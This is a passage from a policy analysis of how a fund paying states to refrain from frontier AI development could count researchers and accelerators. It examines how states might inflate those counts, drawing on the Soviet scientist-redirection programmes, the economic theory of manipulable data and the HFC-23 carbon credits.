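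Lists of conference authors are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model today. *Research and Development* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that companies produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code for several of their largest systems. An engineer who has run training at such a company for three years may have published nothing in that time.

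Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a broader count, using data from Zeki, a company that identifies people by visible work such as papers, data collections and new models. For 2025 it lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 11,100 in Brazil. Many specialise in healthcare or image processing and may never have trained a large language model.

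*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, uses online professional profiles instead. It used a language model to sort 1.6 million profiles from September 2025 into three tiers. The top tier holds people who research or build deep-learning systems, the technology behind today's large models. The middle tier holds software and data professionals, and the bottom tier holds people who know about AI but work in other roles.

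The language model agreed with human judgement on 80 of 100 test profiles. Interface considers that good enough for national totals, but errors could still distort the count for the small top tier. Germany has about 75,000 people in the middle tier and 17,000 in the top one. If the model had wrongly moved 5 per cent of the middle tier into the top one, those 3,750 people would make up more than a fifth of the top tier.

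The loosest definition comes from LinkedIn, which supplies data to the OECD. According to *The AI Workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI site, LinkedIn counts members as AI engineering talent if they have listed at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. The fastest-growing of these skills in 2024 included "AI Productivity" and "AI Strategy". The OECD's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, confirms that members report their own skills. It also warns that India is included even though LinkedIn covers less than 40 per cent of its workforce, the minimum for other countries.

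The OECD has another method that relies less on what workers claim about themselves. It measures how often job advertisements in each occupation ask for AI skills, then applies those rates to employment figures from labour-force surveys. But The State of AI, a trade publication, points out that an employer can raise such a measure by adding AI language to the advertisement for a job that hasn't changed.

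Official statistics on researchers are older and more careful, but they don't list AI researchers separately. OECD (2026) describes two ways of counting the research workforce, by occupation and by whether people work on research and development. The two groups only partly overlap, since many software developers do no research and some research staff aren't scientists or engineers.

### One country, four totals

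The table shows how much Germany's total depends on the definition.

| Who counts | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors with a PhD (Stanford HAI) | about 12,500 |
| People who research or build deep-learning systems (Interface, top tier) | over 17,000 |
| All AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 48,520 |
| All three tiers (Interface) | about 117,000 |

The largest figure for Germany is more than nine times the smallest. Under the product formula, in which researchers have an exponent of 0.3, replacing the smallest with the largest would nearly double Germany's payment if every other figure stayed the same. A payer can avoid most of this discrepancy by using one source for every state, because the formula depends only on the ratio between states. Interface finds more than twice as many AI workers in Germany as Stanford does, but this doesn't affect the payment if Interface's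 counts are higher by the same factor in every state.

The sources disagree about the ratios too. Interface ranks Israel seventh in the world for top-tier researchers and engineers, while Stanford puts it 17th of the 21 countries it lists. Neither ranking includes China. Stanford also counts nearly twice as many authors and inventors in Brazil as in South Korea (11,100 against 5,960), although South Korea has more AI patents per person than any other country. Of these people, 18 per cent of the Brazilians and 42.5 per cent of the South Koreans have a PhD. If the payer counted only people with PhDs, South Korea would lead by about 2,500 to 2,000.

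The totals can also change a lot from one year to the next. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that Interface's count of AI researchers and engineers rose by 117 per cent in Italy and 87 per cent in the Netherlands, and fell by 45 per cent in France. With an exponent of 0.3 on the researcher count and no change in either country's chips, Italy's payment would have risen by 26 per cent and France's would have fallen by 16 per cent.

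Migration probably explains little of this. Stanford's data for 2025 show almost no net movement of top AI authors and inventors into or out of France or Italy, and a small net loss for the Netherlands. Domestic hiring could account for some of the change, and Interface cites falling visa numbers as further evidence of France's decline. But a country rarely loses nearly half of such a workforce in about a year. Science|Business acknowledges that some of the swings may come from the method, and a payer should assume that many do.

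Neither dataset covers China. Zeki's excludes it, and Interface's relies on professional networks that few Chinese workers use. A fund that paid China for restraint would need a separate source to count Chinese researchers, and couldn't compare that count with other countries' figures. The gap would matter less if China paid into the fund instead.

### Origin, employer and departure

A researcher can be counted by country of birth, workplace or employer, and these can be three different countries. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample, counting researchers by where they took their first degree instead of where they worked would have raised China's share from 11 to 29 per cent and cut the American share from 59 to 20 per cent.

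Restraint payments are better based on where researchers work than on their citizenship, because a government can direct people who live under its laws more easily than citizens who live abroad. Citizens abroad sometimes return, as Yang did, but a payer that credited a state with all its emigrants would be paying for a programme that exists only if they return. First degrees are also an unreliable guide to citizenship in some countries. Interface notes that foreigners make up about 18 per cent of undergraduates in the United Kingdom and as many as 28 per cent in Australia and New Zealand.

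Counting the staff of foreign companies raises a similar problem to counting foreign-owned data centres. Bengaluru, India, has more than 207,000 AI professionals by Interface's broad definition, more than twice as many as any American city. It also hosts over 880 centres where multinational companies do technical work. Counting by workplace would add all of these people to India's total, even if their employers keep the models, the code and most of the chips elsewhere.

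These employees still deserve more credit than a foreign cluster does, because an engineer can resign and join a national AI programme, taking along whatever they learned from the old employer. Someone who maintains a shopping website for an American company brings much less useful knowledge than someone who trains its models, but a citywide total doesn't distinguish between them.

Established researchers seem to relocate slowly. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. The ten included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, so a headcount understates how much their departure mattered.

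The flow of newcomers changes much faster. In Stanford's data, the 12-month average net inflow of top AI authors and inventors to the United States fell from a peak of about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Interface found that the share of Chinese-trained people in America's AI workforce fell from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Given Sheehan and Zhuang's results, that drop is more likely to come from fewer people arriving, or from others joining the workforce faster, than from an exodus.

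A restraint agreement could speed up departures, since ambitious researchers would have a reason to leave a state that had banned frontier work. Suppose state B from the earlier example loses 500 of its 2,000 researchers to companies in the payer's country. If the payer counts again every year, B's payment falls by 8 per cent, or about $41 million, because the payer's own companies hired B's staff.

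### What happened when China paid for patents

No one designed these datasets to withstand manipulation by a government that is paid more for a higher count. Under the product formula, one more researcher would bring C about $140,000 a year and A about $600,000, because A has more chips per researcher. Interface cites a median salary of $12,000 for software professionals in India, a figure that state governments there advertise to investors. A recipient with similar wages could hire software developers, call them AI researchers and keep most of the money. It could also relabel its existing civil servants at no cost.

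China's patent subsidies show that a count of research activity can become inflated when governments pay for it. Local governments paid Chinese companies and inventors for patents, which many people also used as a measure of innovation. *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015), a peer-reviewed study, matched patent records with an industrial survey of large and medium-sized companies to test whether patent counts still reflected innovation. Companies that spent more on research still had more patents, so the count was still somewhat informative, but the subsidies had raised it by more than 30 per cent.

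The measured inflation was modest. If a state inflated its researcher count by the same 30 per cent, the product formula would raise its payment by about 8 per cent. But researcher counts would probably rise by more, because changing a job title is much easier than writing a patent application and having an office process it.

InnoCom, China's largest subsidy programme for industrial innovation, produced a market in patents. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in a working paper that the programme appears to have increased the number of patents while lowering their quality. Companies that didn't qualify for the subsidy could write poor patents and sell them to companies that did. Some qualifying companies also bought good patents that their former owners would have put to better use. According to their economic model, the programme did more harm than good, and this trade caused much more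 of the harm than the poor patents subsidised companies wrote themselves.

Countries could trade researchers just as easily. A ministry could pay foreign professors for part-time posts that require a few weeks' presence a year, and two countries could then count the same person. A payer would need to ask how many days each person works and for whom.

*Could government lead the way?* reached a more favourable result, finding that subsidies had improved both the quantity and quality of patents, though the effects weakened over time. It used data on Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 and several indicators of patent quality. The policies it covers mainly subsidised expenses, which may explain part of the difference, since a company that only gets its costs back gains less from a worthless patent than one that earns a reward for it. A restraint payment based on headcount would work more like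 the reward.

China has since begun to abandon the subsidies. *China moves to eliminate patent subsidies amid shift toward quality over quantity*, published by the intellectual-property trade body IIPLA, says that many applicants filed patents to profit from the subsidies rather than to protect real inventions, and that a growing industry of patent agencies helped them.

### Paying weapons scientists after 1992

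Governments have paid scientists directly to keep them out of dangerous work. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost their jobs or much of their pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It began funding civilian research by former weapons scientists in 1994, and a similar centre in Ukraine followed a year later.

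The centres paid senior scientists $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Congress's audit office, scientists proposed projects through their institutes, and their own government had to approve each project and certify that the senior scientists had weapons expertise. The US State Department then reviewed the proposals but couldn't independently verify anyone's experience. Four biological-weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme didn't reach the people there.

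By the end of 2000, after six years of payments, American money had gone to about 9,700 senior scientists. Estimates of the number of people the programme meant to reach still ranged from 30,000 to 75,000, so it had paid between 12 and 32 per cent of them.

Most recipients worked on the projects part-time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer and only 207 worked 200 days or more. If people in each group worked about the middle of its range, together they did the work of roughly 2,100 full-time scientists. The contracts didn't forbid weapons research in the remaining time, and auditors had no right to ask about it. Auditors had to give 20 to 35 days' notice before a visit.

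A separate US Department of Energy programme, which sent some of its payments through the same centres, had less reliable figures. The department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined the records of 97 projects with 6,453 participants and found that 54 per cent had never claimed any weapons experience. An overlapping group of 972 participants were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

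In this case the payer exaggerated the count. Participants declared their own experience, the institute's director and a ministry certified it, and over half declared none. The department counted them anyway, since the number of scientists it supported was one of its main measures of success. Officials running a restraint fund would face the same temptation, because a large number of restrained researchers would make the fund look effective.

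Some of the Energy Department's money also went towards creating new experts. Officials at ten institutes told GAO that it helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. A headcount payment would encourage this on a larger scale, since a state could raise its income by training more people in the skills that the agreement is meant to leave unused.

There is some evidence that the payments worked. Ball and Gerber, in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Russian grants made no such difference. The survey is better evidence than the number of people paid, but it measured what scientists said they would consider, not what they did, and those who won Western grants may already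 have been more attached to the West.

A programme that succeeds with most researchers can still fail because of a few exceptions. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. Expertise can also spread without anyone emigrating. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000). A state paid according to a count of its AI researchers could likewise keep all of them at home and still let them teach foreign engineers.

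AI researchers should be easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists, since many have published papers or worked for known companies. But governments would have more reason to add names, because a restraint fund would pay them directly. The Moscow centre paid money into scientists' own bank accounts, so the government that certified them gained little from a longer list.

### When AI does part of the research

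Headcount may matter less if AI systems do more AI research. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

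These figures all come from the companies themselves, which gain customers and investors if people believe them. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes an outside test in which agents were given questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases prove little, and models have improved since, but the results suggest that writing code is easier to automate than judging what is worth doing.

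If the companies are roughly right, the weight on researchers should fall over time. With exponents of 0.9 for chips and 0.1 for researchers, the product formula would cut B's payment from $491 million to $270 million and C's from $93 million to $62 million. B, whose main strength is its 2,000 researchers, would lose almost half its payment because of two American companies' self-reported figures.

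The change might also not apply to B at all. AI systems that do research run on accelerators, which the index already counts, and they belong to the leading companies. Anthropic's staff can use its best models without limit, while a state under a restraint agreement would have only the models those companies sell or release. If the payer's government could cut off that access, B would need its own researchers almost as much as before.

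## When buying hardware to raise the payment is profitable

A government can relabel civil servants as AI researchers at no cost, but accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Whether a state would buy them to raise its payment depends mostly on arithmetic. The marginal payment is the extra amount a state receives each year for one more accelerator. Buying that accelerator pays when:

marginal payment × years of payment > price − value in use or resale

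The right-hand side is the chip's net cost. State A from the earlier example has 100,000 H100e and receives $1 billion a year under the product formula. Accelerators have an exponent of 0.7 in that formula, so 1 per cent more accelerators raise the payment by about 0.7 per cent. An extra 1,000 chips therefore add about $7 million a year, which is $7,000 a chip, or $35,000 a chip over five years. If a chip costs $30,000 and resells for $10,000 at the end, its net cost is $20,000, so A makes $15,000 on each extra chip even if it never uses it.

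These calculations leave out interest. With the payments and the resale spread over five years, the purchase returns about 13 per cent a year, which is more than most governments pay to borrow.

Each extra chip raises the payment by a little less than the one before, so A would keep buying until the marginal payment fell to $4,000 a year, a fifth of a chip's net cost. It would then own about 646,000 H100e and collect $3.7 billion a year. The extra 546,000 chips would have a net cost of $10.9 billion and bring in $13.5 billion over five years. To remove A's incentive to buy even one extra chip, the payer would have to lower the whole payment scale until A received about $571 million a year for its original 100,000 chips, which A might not accept.

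The table shows how much one more H100e would add to each state's yearly payment under the three formulas. At a net cost of $20,000, buying is profitable where the figure is above $4,000. State A has the weakest incentive to buy of the three states.

| Formula | A (100,000 H100e) | B (20,000) | C (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $7,000 | $17,200 | $13,100 |
| Weighted sum of shares | $1,800 | $7,600 | $8,700 |
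| Minimum | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

B and C would buy chips under every formula. Under the product formula, a chip is worth more to a state with many researchers per chip, and B's ratio is twenty times A's. Under the minimum formula, A already has more accelerators than its 500 researchers can use, while B and C have too few. A payer that watched only the states with the most hardware would miss those with the strongest incentive to buy.

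### The condition at 2026 prices

American server prices in 2026 are close enough to $30,000 per H100e that buying idle chips would usually be profitable for A. IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy that compiles other companies' price guides, lists a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000 and one with eight newer B200s at $400,000 to $500,000. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* gives an American price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300s, a later chip in the same Blackwell generation as the B200. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a repost that relays newspaper and bank reports, cites American listings from $770,000 to $1.2 million.

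The table assumes that a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e and that chips lose value evenly over six years, so after five years a chip is worth a sixth of its price. The last column gives the yearly payment for A's 100,000 chips above which buying more chips would be profitable. These thresholds replace the $571 million.

| Server with eight chips | Price per H100e | Net cost per H100e | A's payment above which buying pays |
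|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $250,000–320,000 | $31,000–40,000 | $26,000–33,000 | $744m–952m |
| B200, $400,000–500,000 | $20,000–25,000 | $17,000–21,000 | $476m–595m |
| B300, $550,000 | $27,500 | $23,000 | $655m |
| B300, $770,000–1.2m | $38,500–60,000 | $32,000–50,000 | $917m–1.43bn |
| B300 in China, $3m | $150,000 | $125,000 | $3.6bn |

At $1 billion a year, A profits if an H100e costs less than $42,000, which rules out only the more expensive American B300 listings and the Chinese price. B and C receive higher marginal payments under the product formula, so they would profit at every American price but not at the Chinese one.

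The resale value is the least certain figure. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its figures for used chips are not a record of actual sales. Barkr, which publishes a resale index, put used prices in March 2026 at 18 per cent above their July 2024 level, after adjusting for the mix of models. But Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes used H100s selling for up to $50,000 in mid-2024, then falling sharply in price as supply recovered. A state that bought at that peak and kept the chips for five years would probably have lost money even with the payment.

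### Chips that also earn rent

A state can rent out its chips. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per H100 per hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An H100 rented at $2.74 for 70 per cent of the year earns about $16,800 before the costs of electricity, staff and the building. That would repay the price of the chip in two or three years.

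If rents stay that high, a chip can be worth more in use than it costs to buy, and the state has a commercial reason to buy it without any restraint payment. The payment matters more for data centres that would otherwise lose money. Suppose A builds one in a place with few customers and rents out each H100 for only a fifth of the year. Each chip earns $4,800 a year, or $24,000 over five years, but loses at least $26,000 of its value over the same period, so no commercial owner would build the site. A would build it if the payer added $7,000 a year per chip. Such a site is harder to challenge than a warehouse of sealed boxes, because it has real customers and a plausible business plan.

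Rents also change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Trackers also report different rents for newer chips. In late November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour, while a tracker that Freedom Bunker cites put it at $7.19. A payer would struggle to tell which purchases made commercial sense when one estimate of a chip's rent is about 50% higher than another.

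If the payer counts chips only once and then pays for five years, the state can rent chips just for the count. Renting an H100 for a week at $2.74 an hour costs about $460, and A would collect $35,000 for it.

### A fixed fund is a contest

The product formula puts no limit on the payer's bill. A payer can cap the bill by setting aside a fixed sum and dividing it among the states by share, as the weighted sum does, but the states then compete for the same money. The economist Gordon Tullock described such contests in 1980.

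Suppose three identical states split $9 billion in proportion to what each spends on chips, and the chips have no other value. If two of them spend $2 billion each, the third gets 9x/(x + 4) billion for spending x billion. Spending $1 billion wins it $1.8 billion, a gain of $0.8 billion. Spending $2 billion wins $3 billion, a gain of $1 billion, and spending $3 billion wins $3.86 billion, a gain of only $0.86 billion. Its best choice is to match the others at $2 billion. All three are in the same position, so together they spend $6 billion, or two-thirds of the fund, and each ends up with the third it would have received if nobody had spent anything. For n identical states the result is:

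total spending = fund × (n − 1)/n

Two states waste half the fund and ten states waste nine-tenths.

States already own chips, which reduces the waste. If three identical states with 100,000 H100e each shared $1 billion a year for five years, one more chip would bring its owner about $11,000, so none of them would buy at a net cost of $20,000 per chip. The two-thirds figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on the waste for three states, which they approach when the fund is large compared with the hardware they already have.

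Whether a state gains or loses depends on its size. In the weighted sum for A, B and C, the part that depends on accelerators is fixed at $1.14 billion a year. If each state keeps buying chips, at a net cost of $20,000 each, until another would be unprofitable, A buys none, while B and C each reach a total of about 55,000 H100e. Together they buy some 85,000 chips, and A's payment falls from $1 billion to $632 million a year. C gains about $260 million over five years after paying for its chips. B loses about $120 million, but it would have lost $260 million if C had bought its chips and B had bought none. B would therefore prefer a rule that stopped both of them from buying, and A would prefer it even more.

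### Real purchases and false figures

Baseline inflation means raising the measured stock to get a larger payment. A state can do this by acquiring real chips or by reporting false figures. To report false figures, it has to forge an inventory, perhaps pay a bribe, and risk losing the payment if an inspector finds out. The payer loses money, but the number of accelerators in the world doesn't increase.

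Real purchases do more damage to an agreement meant to limit frontier AI. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, A would need 16 weeks for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP with 100,000 H100e. If A kept buying until it was no longer profitable, it would own 646,000 and need about 17 days. The payer would spend $3.7 billion a year on A's restraint, and the purchases this encouraged would cut the time A needs to break its promise by more than four-fifths.

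An audit wouldn't stop a state from buying chips to raise its payment, since the chips exist and their serial numbers match real sales. Stricter inspection could even increase such purchases, because a state that finds it too risky to report false figures may buy real hardware instead if the formula still makes that profitable. A payer that tightens its counting without lowering the marginal payment may therefore replace fraud with a real build-up.

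How much hardware the world gains from A's purchases depends on whether chip makers can raise output. If they can't, A takes chips away from other buyers and leaves them idle in a warehouse, so hoarding could help slightly for a while. But the extra orders also raise prices and give chip makers a reason to expand, and A can still use the idle chips if the agreement ends.

The index is also more accurate after a real purchase than after a false report, because a state that buys 500,000 accelerators to raise its payment can do more frontier work than before and gives up more by holding back. But paying in full for that added capacity rewards the purchase, which the state would not have made without the scheme. The payer wants to know what the state would have had without the scheme, and no count taken after the purchase can show that.

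### The theory of manipulable measures

Economists have studied how to base decisions on data that people can alter. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, considered two parties who share a risk. One has an uncertain income, which both can observe, but that party can falsify the observation at a cost. Among contracts that give no reason to falsify, the best one ignores income in its lowest range and then rises with it, by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. The underlying reason is that nobody pays to fake a unit that earns less than it costs to fake. For a restraint payment, this gives:

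marginal payment × years of payment ≤ cost of adding one unit to the count

If a state can cheat on paper, the profitability condition can be reversed to limit the payment, with the cost of faking a chip replacing the chip's net cost. The total payment for a chip then can't exceed what it costs to fake one. If a state can fake a chip for $500, a payer relying on this rule alone could offer no more than $100 a year for it over five years. Lacker and Weinberg found that the best contract overall may tolerate some falsification, because a payment flat enough to prevent all of it can sacrifice too much of the contract's purpose.

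Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, asked how much weight a decision should put on a figure that people can inflate to different degrees. In their model a person, or here a state, reports:

x = η + mβγ

For accelerators, x is the measured stock and η is the stock the state would have held anyway. The weight β is how strongly the payment responds to x, γ is how easily the state can add chips, and m is the size of the stakes. If every state had the same γ, the payer could subtract the same inflation from each and recover η. But a state with cash and friendly suppliers can add chips more easily than a state with neither, so both might report 50,000 chips although the first would have had only 20,000 without the payment.

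When η and γ vary equally and are uncorrelated, and m equals 1, a payer that takes the figures at face value uses a weight of 1. If it re-estimates the weight after each round of inflation, it settles at 0.68. The best weight is 0.59. In the model, a weight of 1 gives the same average squared error as ignoring the data and giving everybody the average. The error falls to 32 per cent of that level at 0.68 and 29 per cent at 0.59, so nearly all the improvement in this example comes from expecting inflation at all. Frankel and Kartik show that the further step from 0.68 to 0.59 can matter much more with other numbers. The best weight also falls as the stakes rise, to about 0.42 if m doubles, so a more generous fund should react less to the count.

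A payer would find the lower weight hard to keep. Once states inflate less, the data become more reliable, and the best weight for the data the payer then has would be 0.74. Recipients with large stocks would point this out at every review. If the payer gives in, states expect it to give in again, and the inflation returns.

Frankel and Kartik assume that the decision-maker cares about η and little about γ, which fits restraint payments poorly. Their result can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about γ. Here γ stands for money and access to suppliers, which are part of a state's ability to reach the frontier, so a payer could reasonably decide that a state able to buy half a million chips deserves a larger payment than one that can't. That weakens the accuracy argument for a low weight, but the model also leaves out the harm that manipulation itself does, which in this case is that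 states acquire more accelerators.

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extends the problem to several measures combined into one score, as a capacity index combines chips, power and researchers. Each measure is its natural level plus a distortion, and the cost of distorting rises with the square of the amount:

x = η + d, at a cost of d²/2δ

Here δ is how easily the state can distort that measure. If the score gives the measure a weight w, the state adds distortion d until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at d = wδ. Halving the weight therefore halves the distortion. The most accurate score gives some measures less weight than a statistician would, and others more, so that the score stays right on average. Ball finds that the reduction in a measure's weight is larger when states differ more in how easily they can distort it, and also when the measure is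 more informative. Accelerators could therefore lose more weight than power or researchers because they are the best guide to capacity.

The decision-maker should also see only the total score. A decision-maker who saw its parts would undo the weights, which would bring back the incentive to distort the measurements. An independent agency could compute a capacity index and give the payer only the total, but the governments that vote the money would probably insist on seeing the parts. A published formula with fixed payments would commit them more firmly. In Ball's model, a decision-maker who can commit to the final decision as well as the score uses smaller weights and loses less information. Ball also cites a field experiment in which a rule designed to account for manipulation did better than one that ignored it, which is some evidence that these models work in practice.

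In Ball's model, each further unit of distortion costs more than the last. This may be true of forged papers, since a bigger lie is easier to notice, but the 10,000th chip costs about as much as the first. If the payment rose linearly with the number of chips, a state would therefore buy either none or as many as it could finance, unless the payment for each extra chip fell or chip prices rose as it bought more.

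Some payments depend on passing a threshold. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied tests that approve or reject, such as emissions tests for cars, when the applicant can falsify what the test measures. The best test sets an official standard stricter than the real one. Below it, an applicant still has some chance of approval:

chance of approval = p − cost of faking the official standard, or zero if that is negative

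An applicant below the official standard gains nothing by faking it if the cost of faking is at least the value of approval multiplied by the chance of getting it. When faking is expensive enough, the test can sort everyone correctly. Suppose a payer wants to give $1 billion to every state that has at least 50,000 accelerators, and adding a chip has a net cost of $20,000. The payer announces a threshold of 100,000. A state with 60,000 chips spends $800 million to reach it and comes out $200 million ahead. A state with 40,000 would have to spend $1.2 billion, so it stays out.

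Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it helps the tester approve the right applicants. With real chips, every deserving state below the threshold would buy up to 50,000 accelerators it doesn't need, so the payer would get an accurate list by causing the build-up it wanted to prevent. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) comes closer to what a payer needs, noting that rules which leave no reason to falsify spare applicants the cost of doing so and avoid harm to outsiders.

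Perez-Richet and Skreta find that if falsification costs nothing, the tester learns something useful only by detecting it. Declared plans are close to that case because there is nothing yet to inspect. Measured inputs help because changing them costs something.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who repeatedly tests a worker on probation and can't commit to future decisions. A bad worker can pay to fake good results, and the need to deter this limits how intensively the employer can test. The more that depends on one result, the more a bad worker gains by faking it. An employer who can commit would keep the test the same throughout, even when almost sure whether the worker is good. A restraint fund has no final decision to hire or fire, but one count that fixed payments for a decade would similarly encourage more manipulation than ten counts that each fixed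 one year's payment.

### Why a state might not buy

The profitability condition assumes that a state can buy as many chips as it likes, but export licences often prevent this. The United States already requires a licence to export advanced chips to several states likely to receive payments, and according to Hindustan Times, Nvidia has asked its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If the United States is the payer, it can refuse to license chips that would only raise the payment it owes.

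Buyers in China can still find banned chips, but at much higher prices. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that an eight-chip server sells for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. Some of the listings may come from middlemen or scammers, and even if they are genuine, buying at these prices to inflate a baseline would be unprofitable.

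How strict licences are depends on the government that issues them. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the American Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in 2026. Controls can also make chips cheaper for buyers they don't cover. After the November rule, Freedom Bunker relayed a Goldman Sachs note about an unusual number of used B300 systems for sale, as operators in South-East Asia lost Chinese customers. Multi-year rents for some chips had reportedly fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks, though the main rental indices had not. A recipient in Europe or Latin America that had a licence, or didn't need one, could buy at a discount.

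Shortages delay purchases more than they prevent them. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, citing the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, puts the wait at 26 to 40 weeks. A state that learned of the scheme three months before the count could not get new chips in time. A's extra 546,000 H100e would be about 218,000 Blackwell chips, or 7 per cent of the 3 million that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025, so the order would be large but not impossible. Shortages also keep resale prices and rents high, which lowers the net cost of any chips that arrive.

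Depreciation affects how many chips a state buys more than whether it buys any. If A's chips were worth nothing after five years, each would have a net cost of $30,000, still less than the $35,000 that the first extra chip earns. But A would stop at about 167,000 chips instead of 646,000. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that each new generation of accelerators, every 12 to 18 months, lowers the price of older ones, and that a glut can make prices collapse.

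Prices in 2026 have not followed that pattern. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rents for every chip it tracked were 9 to 143 per cent above what straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that customers renewing leases on older chips had paid up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Both companies have an interest in strong chip prices, and a few years of high prices are weak evidence of what a chip will fetch in 2031.

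A state would often reach the limit of its budget while buying more hardware was still profitable. A would need to spend $16.4 billion upfront to collect an extra $2.7 billion a year. Under the product formula, B would profit from buying until it had about 2.6 million H100e, more than a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Reaching that level would cost it about $77 billion. Few finance ministries would borrow on that scale against a payment that a foreign legislature must renew. If A bought its 546,000 chips and the payments stopped after three years, it would lose almost $3 billion even if the chips were still worth $10,000 each.

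A state that imported hundreds of thousands of accelerators while promising not to use them would also frighten its neighbours. They could not tell from the shipments whether it was collecting a payment or preparing to break the agreement, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets members sabotage the hardware of a state that is preparing to break it. Under a fixed fund, A would have $368 million a year at stake, and so a reason to find out what B and C were buying. But suspicion can also lead states to buy. If B believes that C has already ordered its chips, the contest gives B a reason to order too, even though B would be better off if neither did.

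## What happened when other payments followed measured capacity

Many states could in theory profit from buying accelerators they don't need, but evidence on whether they would has to come from other schemes that paid for measured capacity or output, or allocated rights based on it. In several of these schemes the recipients were companies, which usually respond to profit faster than governments do.

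### Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, also produce a small amount of an unwanted gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air. Polluters in rich countries bought these credits and could then emit more themselves. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

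The regulators foresaw that a plant might make extra HFC-23 in order to destroy it. For most plants, they calculated credits as:

credits = 11,700 × tonnes of HCFC-22 produced × waste ratio

The waste ratio is the weight of HFC-23 that a plant makes for each tonne of HCFC-22. Regulators capped both the output and the waste ratio that counted towards a plant's credits. Output counted only up to the plant's best year between 2000 and 2004. The waste ratio counted only up to its lowest yearly figure in the same period, or 3 per cent if that was lower. New plants couldn't take part, because governments had recognised, in a decision recorded by the UNFCCC (the UN's climate body), that crediting them could raise world production.

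At a waste ratio of 3 per cent, a plant earned 351 credits for each tonne of HCFC-22 it made, worth about €3,500 at €10 a credit. The Chinese government took 65 per cent of this in tax, leaving about €1,200. In 2008 the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell to a record low of 8,000 yuan a tonne, or roughly €800. A plant could therefore earn more from its waste than from its product, and might have profited even if it had released the refrigerant instead of selling it.

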